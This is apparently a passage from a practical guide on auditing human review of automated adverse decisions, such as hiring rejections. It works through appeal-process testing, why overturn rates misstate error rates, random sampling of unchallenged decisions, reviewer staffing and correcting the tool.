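The applicant got her interview because she read the notice, spotted the missing job and sent the form before interviews began. Other rejected applicants may have got stuck at any of these points. The company can find some of the obstacles before launch by watching people try to use the process, but it will find others only by counting what happens afterwards.

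### Testing before launch

The most useful test participants are people who have recently received an adverse decision. A colleague will probably read every line of a rejection email, but somebody who has had twelve of them that month may stop after the first line. Job centres, advice charities and tenants' groups can help find participants, and the company should pay participants for their time. The group should include people who use a screen reader, people who read slowly or in a second language, and people who do everything on a phone.

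If the company recruits test participants from its own rejected applicants, it must promise that taking part will not affect any application, and keep the recordings away from its recruiters. Participants should work on an invented case so that they don't have to discuss their own. If a participant mentions a real decision they want to challenge, the tester should help them send a request for review after the session.

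The test instructions shouldn't say "Please request a human review," because that reveals to participants that the right exists and what the company calls it. The tester can instead hand over a phone showing the notice and a one-page work history, and say, "You applied for this job and this arrived. What would you do?" The history should contradict the notice for most participants but match it for a few, to check that people can also understand a correct rejection.

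The company should set its pass criteria before the first session, or it may be tempted to decide afterwards that 12 out of 20 is quite good. For a test with 20 people, the criteria might be:

| Task | What counts as a pass | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the notice | Says that the company recorded 4 months and required 12 | 18 |
| Decide what to do | Finds the review link without a hint | 16 |
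| Make the request | Mentions the missing job and sends the form within ten minutes | 18 |
| Return the next day | Finds the date by which the company will answer | 18 |
| Read a result letter that says no | Explains the reason and where to go next | 16 |

Some faults should delay the launch even if only one person encounters them. For example, a participant may think she has sent a request when she hasn't, or a screen reader may be unable to find the "Send" button.

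Small tests are good at finding faults but poor at measuring how common they are. If a fault affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants will meet it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In 1993 the usability researchers Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer estimated that *p* averaged 31% in the projects they studied. Five participants would have an 84% chance of revealing a fault that common. For a fault that affects one person in ten, the chance is only 41% with five participants and 88% with twenty. It therefore makes sense to test with five people, fix what they find, and test again with others. But tests this small can't measure the pass rate precisely, since even 18 passes out of 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 68% to 99%.

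For accessibility, the usual target is level AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. Two requirements in version 2.2 matter a lot here. A form shouldn't make people retype information they have already entered in the same process, and signing in shouldn't depend on remembering a password unless the form offers help or another method. Testing needs a person with a screen reader as well as software, which can detect a missing button label but not one that makes no sense. The notice, the emails and the phone line need the same checks as the form.

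Testing should include reviewers too. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends usability and accessibility testing with the staff who oversee a system. It calls for accessible and user-friendly appeals but does not ask for the same testing with affected people. A company should test with both groups, then send a few test requests through every channel when it counts the steps.

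### A month of figures

Suppose a large employer makes 10,000 adverse decisions in a month, and 500 of them are wrong, meaning that a careful reviewer with the correct facts would have decided differently under the employer's own criteria. The employer does not know about the 500 and can see only that 6,000 people opened the notice, 300 started a request, 180 submitted one, and 90 won.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | How it can mislead |
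|---|---|---|---|
| Notice seen | People who opened the notice ÷ notices sent | 6,000 ÷ 10,000 = 60% | Some email programs open messages automatically |
| Request started | Requests started ÷ people who saw the notice | 300 ÷ 6,000 = 5% | Callers and letter writers may be missing |
| Completion rate | Requests submitted ÷ requests started | 180 ÷ 300 = 60% | A form that deters people before they start can score well |
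| Time to answer | Days from receipt to result | Median, and the slowest tenth | Difficult cases that are still open drop out of the figures |
| Overturn rate | Decisions changed ÷ decisions reviewed | 90 ÷ 180 = 50% | It covers only people who asked |

A start rate of 5% is hard to judge on its own because it doesn't show whether the people asking for a review are the ones who received wrong decisions. Here, 5% of the decisions were also wrong, but the 90 successful requests corrected only 18% of them, leaving 410 people with uncorrected decisions.

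The early stages limit what a better form could do. If the 500 people with wrong decisions were as likely as everyone else to open the notice, 200 of them never saw it. A perfect form could have helped at most the other 300, or 60%, so the employer should look at its emails and letters before it redesigns the form again.

The employer should group all these figures by the month of the original decision. A request about a March rejection may not get an answer until May, so dividing May's reversals by May's decisions would compare different groups of people. In their theoretical paper *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, insist on the same method for content moderation.

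### Why the overturn rate does not reveal the error rate

The tool is wrong 5% of the time, but neither a newspaper nor the employer could work that out from the requests. A newspaper might take the 50% overturn rate to mean that the tool is wrong half the time. The employer might reply that it had to reverse only 90 of 10,000 decisions, so the tool is wrong 0.9% of the time.

The 180 requesters selected themselves, and probably included many people who knew of a mistake and some confident people who had no case. Nobody reviewed the other 9,820 decisions, so the number of wrong decisions among the 10,000 could be anywhere from 90 (0.9%), if all the unreviewed ones were correct, to 9,910 (99.1%), if all of them were wrong. The upper figure is absurd only because of what we assume about the tool, as the request data are consistent with it.

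American health insurance offers a comparison. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018) reported that patients and providers appealed only 1% of denials in 2014–16, and that insurers reversed 75% of those appealed. The office's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used expert review of a random sample of 430 denials from one week in 2019 to estimate that 13% of refused prior authorisation requests and 18% of refused payments met Medicare's coverage rules.

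The two studies cover different years and different mixes of cases. Some of the 13% may have been permissible, because the official guidance was unclear about when insurers could add their own clinical criteria. But using the 75% as an error rate would probably have overstated errors by a factor of four or more.

Changes in the overturn rate are no easier to interpret. Suppose the employer improves its notice and requests double to 360, of which 130 succeed. The overturn rate falls from 50% to 36%, although the process now corrects 26% of the wrong decisions instead of 18%. If the reviewers instead became stricter and granted only 45 of the original 180 requests, the overturn rate would halve. That might look like an improvement in the tool, but 45 more people would be left with a wrong decision.

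Overturned decisions can still prove that a system is performing badly. Agarwal and colleagues treat the number of overturned decisions as a minimum count of errors. If the employer reversed 90 decisions because they were wrong, at least 90 were wrong, regardless of who chose to request a review. If it had promised in advance that no more than 0.5% of its adverse decisions would be wrong, those 90 reversals would show that it broke the promise. That conclusion would hold unless more than 44% of the reversals were favours or otherwise did not correct real errors.

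Reversals that depend on new evidence don't count towards this minimum, because the original decision may have been right on the information available. The applicant's case does count, since her earlier job was on her application from the start. The test can show that the error rate is higher than the employer promised, but it can't confirm that the promise was kept. If the employer had promised an error rate below 3%, the 90 reversals would not contradict it, even though the real rate was 5%.

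The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. The official template covers precision, recall and the method used to calculate them, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that the rules do not define accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of decisions that nobody overturned. By that measure, the employer's tool would be 99.1% accurate, and the employer could raise the figure to 100% by refusing every request.

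### Checking decisions that nobody challenged

To estimate its error rate, the employer has to look at decisions that nobody asked it to review. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests approximating a system's errors by reviewing a set of cases more intensively than usual. The cases should be a random sample, and the reviewers should follow the same steps as for a real request, starting with the source records.

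If the employer checked 400 of the 9,820 unreviewed decisions, it would expect to find about 17 wrong, or 4.2%. The 95% margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, using the approximation 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share found wrong and *n* is the number checked. The employer could then estimate that between about 220 and 600 of the unreviewed decisions were wrong, which is a wide range but much narrower than the 0 to 9,820 possible without a check.

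The margin of error depends mainly on how many decisions the employer checks, and very little on how many it made. In a specimen report from the U.S. Department of Labor, which oversees random checks of refused unemployment claims, a sample of 128 cases out of 24,304 gives an estimated error rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points. Checking a fixed percentage of decisions is therefore a poor rule. The EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate. For this employer, that would be 1,000 logs, more than it needs for a rough estimate. For a firm with 80 decisions, it would be eight, too few for the firm to learn much.

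At an hour and a half each, 400 random checks would take 600 hours, compared with 270 for all the month's requests. The employer could instead check 100 a month and combine four months of results, as long as the tool and the vacancies stay much the same. It should also correct the wrong decisions it finds, because leaving a rejection in place after recording that the person deserved an interview would be hard to justify.

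Checking a sample doesn't help people outside it, and the EDPS warns that it often comes too late to prevent harm. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An employer that does this has to give those cases less weight when calculating the overall rate. Reviewers of a sample also can't catch an error they share with the tool. If the tool doesn't count part-time work as experience and the reviewers don't either, they will confirm every rejection based on that mistake.

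### Measures by group

An overall figure can hide a group that hardly uses the process. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 people received their notice in Spanish:

| | Spanish notice | English notice |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decisions | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Requests submitted | 12 (0.6%) | 168 (2.1%) |
| Decisions overturned | 8 (67%) | 82 (49%) |

The Spanish readers were less than a third as likely to request a review. With 12 requests, their higher overturn rate could be chance. It could also mean that the tool makes more mistakes about them, or that only people with very strong cases got through a poor translation. Either of the last two explanations would be a reason to look at the notice.

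A random check can separate these possibilities, but a proportionate sample of 400 would include only 80 Spanish readers. At an error rate of about 4%, the margin of error for that group would be more than 4 percentage points. Checking 200 people from each group would reduce it to under 3 points. The employer should compare the groups in this way at every stage, including notices seen and time to answer.

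Employers usually have a record of a person's language and device, but often not of their disability or ethnicity, and people may reasonably refuse to give such details to a company that has just rejected them. An optional survey, with the answers stored apart from the case files, is a reasonable compromise, although the people who answer may differ from those who don't. The employer should not publish figures for a group so small that colleagues could identify its members.

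### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

A survey costs much less than 400 file checks, so an organisation may prefer to ask requesters whether the process was fair. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) studied what affects such judgements. They told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had refused. The story had 24 versions, which varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the system had low confidence, whether and how Kim could contest the refusal, and whether the loan was for a home or a holiday.

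Participants thought the bank's information was fairer when it included an explanation, and the procedure fairer when Kim could contest the decision. They rated the procedure about the same, with no significant difference, whether Kim could send new information to the original decision-maker or have a different person decide again. Human oversight of the first decision had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that participants may have regarded the decision as the machine's with or without oversight.

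Participants thought Kim had little say even when Kim could contest the decision. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's ability to express a view at −1.84 with no way to contest, and at −0.81 and −0.65 with the two kinds of appeal. Their ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed negative. These results support letting people explain themselves and responding to what they write, though the experiment did not test a conversation with a reviewer.

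These results differ from those of Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that no form of appeal made content moderation seem fairer. The difference may be due to the subject, or to how participants encountered the decision. Yurrita and colleagues asked English speakers to judge somebody else's refusal, and people might react differently to being refused a loan themselves.

A bank could also earn better ratings with a clear explanation and an appeal form, and still uphold every wrong refusal.

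People also tend to think a process is fairer when they win. Suppose 90% of the employer's successful requesters are satisfied and 40% of the unsuccessful ones are, so overall satisfaction is 65%. If the employer granted all 180 requests, satisfaction might rise to 90%, but half of the results would be wrong. The survey would also leave out the 410 people with uncorrected errors who never asked for a review.

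Surveys are still useful for finding rude replies and confusing letters. The employer should report winners' and losers' answers separately. It would probably learn most by asking the losers whether the reply dealt with what they had written.

### How many reviewers the process needs

At 1.5 hours each, 180 requests take 270 hours. If a reviewer has 120 working hours a month for reviews, the employer needs 270 ÷ 120 = 2.25 reviewers. Three would be sensible, because requests arrive in bunches and a team with no spare time cannot catch up after a busy week. The 100 monthly random checks would need another 1.25 reviewers.

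The 1.5-hour average may change with the kind of request. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals in online retail and found that reviews took an average of 4.89 investigative steps when the decision changed and 2.00 when it didn't. Suppose the employer's reviewers spend two hours on each decision they change and one hour on each they uphold. If the overturn rate rose from 50% to 70%, the average would rise to 1.7 hours and the same 180 requests would need 2.55 reviewers. Some errors are quick to confirm, as the applicant's was, so the employer should time its own cases.

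Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects waiting time to the number of open cases. The formula is *L* = *λW*, where *L* is the average number of open cases, *λ* the number that arrive each day and *W* the average number of days a case stays open. If the employer receives 180 requests in a 30-day month, or six a day, and each stays open for 15 days, it will have 90 open cases on average.

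A manager can also use the formula to estimate waiting time. If 150 cases are usually open and six arrive each day, people wait 25 days on average. The formula applies to long-run averages in a process that is keeping up with its work, so it won't give the right answer while a backlog is growing.

If requests double to 360 a month, the work doubles to 540 hours, which needs 4.5 reviewers. With enough staff to keep the average at 15 days, there would be 180 open cases.

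If the employer still has three reviewers, they can complete 240 reviews a month, or eight a day, while twelve new requests arrive each day. The backlog grows by four a day, from 90 open cases to 360 after about 68 days. If the reviewers take requests in order, someone who applies then will wait about 45 days, the limit in Colorado, and everyone who applies later will get a late answer. The employer has about two months to find help, which is not long if it has to recruit and train people.

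It could also meet its deadlines by cutting each review from an hour and a half to an hour. Its response times would look fine, but reviewers would have less time to read each file. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift. At 1.5 hours a case, a reviewer with 120 hours a month can do 80 reviews, or four on each of 20 working days. A limit near that number would force managers to admit that they need more staff.

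It is better to train some people from other departments in advance and to put requests in order of when the harm becomes permanent.

### Checking the reviewers

The invented month assumes that the reviewers were right about all 180 requests. Real reviewers make mistakes, and the employer needs some way to measure them. Several indicators in the EDPS checklist are useful for this, even though it concerns the oversight of automated systems more broadly:

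| Indicator | How the employer could measure it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | Add a few invented files with known errors to the queue, and count how many reviewers catch | Files that are obviously fake |
| Override frequency | Count how often staff depart from the tool's output | A low figure has more than one explanation |
| Disagreement rate | Have two people review the same file without seeing each other's result | Two people with the same wrong instructions will agree |
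| Reaction time | Record how long each review takes | Very quick confirmations, or pressure to be quick |

Airport security uses a version of the first method. EDPS describes software that inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans and immediately shows screeners whether they missed one. An employer should keep its invented files out of its other statistics and make sure the files never delay a real person's request.

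Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an audit cited by the EDPS. That could mean the recommendations were good or that officers rarely questioned them. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same point about systems with almost no overrides. A company can learn more by using files where it already knows the right answer to check how often its staff override the tool when it is wrong.

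### Correcting the tool

The employer should record why each decision was overturned, such as a missing job, an out-of-date record or a misapplied rule. The causes in the random sample matter even more, because the employer can use them to estimate how common each fault is among the unreviewed decisions. If 8 of the 17 errors came from missing earlier jobs, about 196 of the 9,820 unreviewed decisions probably have the same fault. The employer can search for applications that list more than one job, correct the records and contact the people it wrongly rejected.

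When inspectors from the HHS Office of Inspector General asked one insurer in their sample about a refused $108 physical therapy claim, the insurer discovered that its software had matched the provider to the wrong tax number. It reported that the same error might have affected 163 other claims, which might have gone unnoticed if an appeal had simply led to payment of the $108.

The cause is sometimes outside the model. NELP's *A State of Improper Denial* (2025), a brief by an American workers' rights organisation, notes that some improper refusals of unemployment benefits begin when workers misunderstand a question on the application. Rewriting the question might prevent that misunderstanding, which retraining a model would not fix.

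EDPS recommends using feedback from affected people to retrain or update the system. This needs care because half of the reviewed decisions in the invented month were wrong, compared with 5% of all decisions. A tool trained only on reviewed decisions could end up treating half of all rejections as mistakes.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a related problem in medicine. Whether doctors can observe a neurological patient's recovery depends on their treatment decisions, so testing a model only on patients with known outcomes gives a biased estimate of its performance. Similarly, an employer can't observe how the candidates it rejects would have performed. It can use overturned decisions to find faults, but it needs the random sample to estimate how common those faults are.

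Someone must also have the authority to stop the tool. DLA Piper argues that repeated successful appeals should lead to repairs as well as individual corrections. The EDPS argues that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until its owner has fixed it. The employer could set a threshold for suspending the tool in advance, because agreeing on one would be harder after a bad result. For example, it could decide to suspend automatic ranking if a random check finds that more than 8% of rejections were wrong.

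The employer should repeat the checks after every update, and also when conditions change but the tool does not. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied property valuations in Cook County, Illinois, which overvalued cheaper homes relative to expensive ones. In the southern suburbs, prices rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, so this bias shrank by nearly a fifth even though the official values stayed fixed. A hiring tool could become more or less biased if the employer began advertising a different kind of job.

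After the tool is repaired, the employer can run the month's applications through it again to see which rankings change. The employer should then check a fresh random sample, because a tool adjusted to handle the old files correctly may still fail on new ones.
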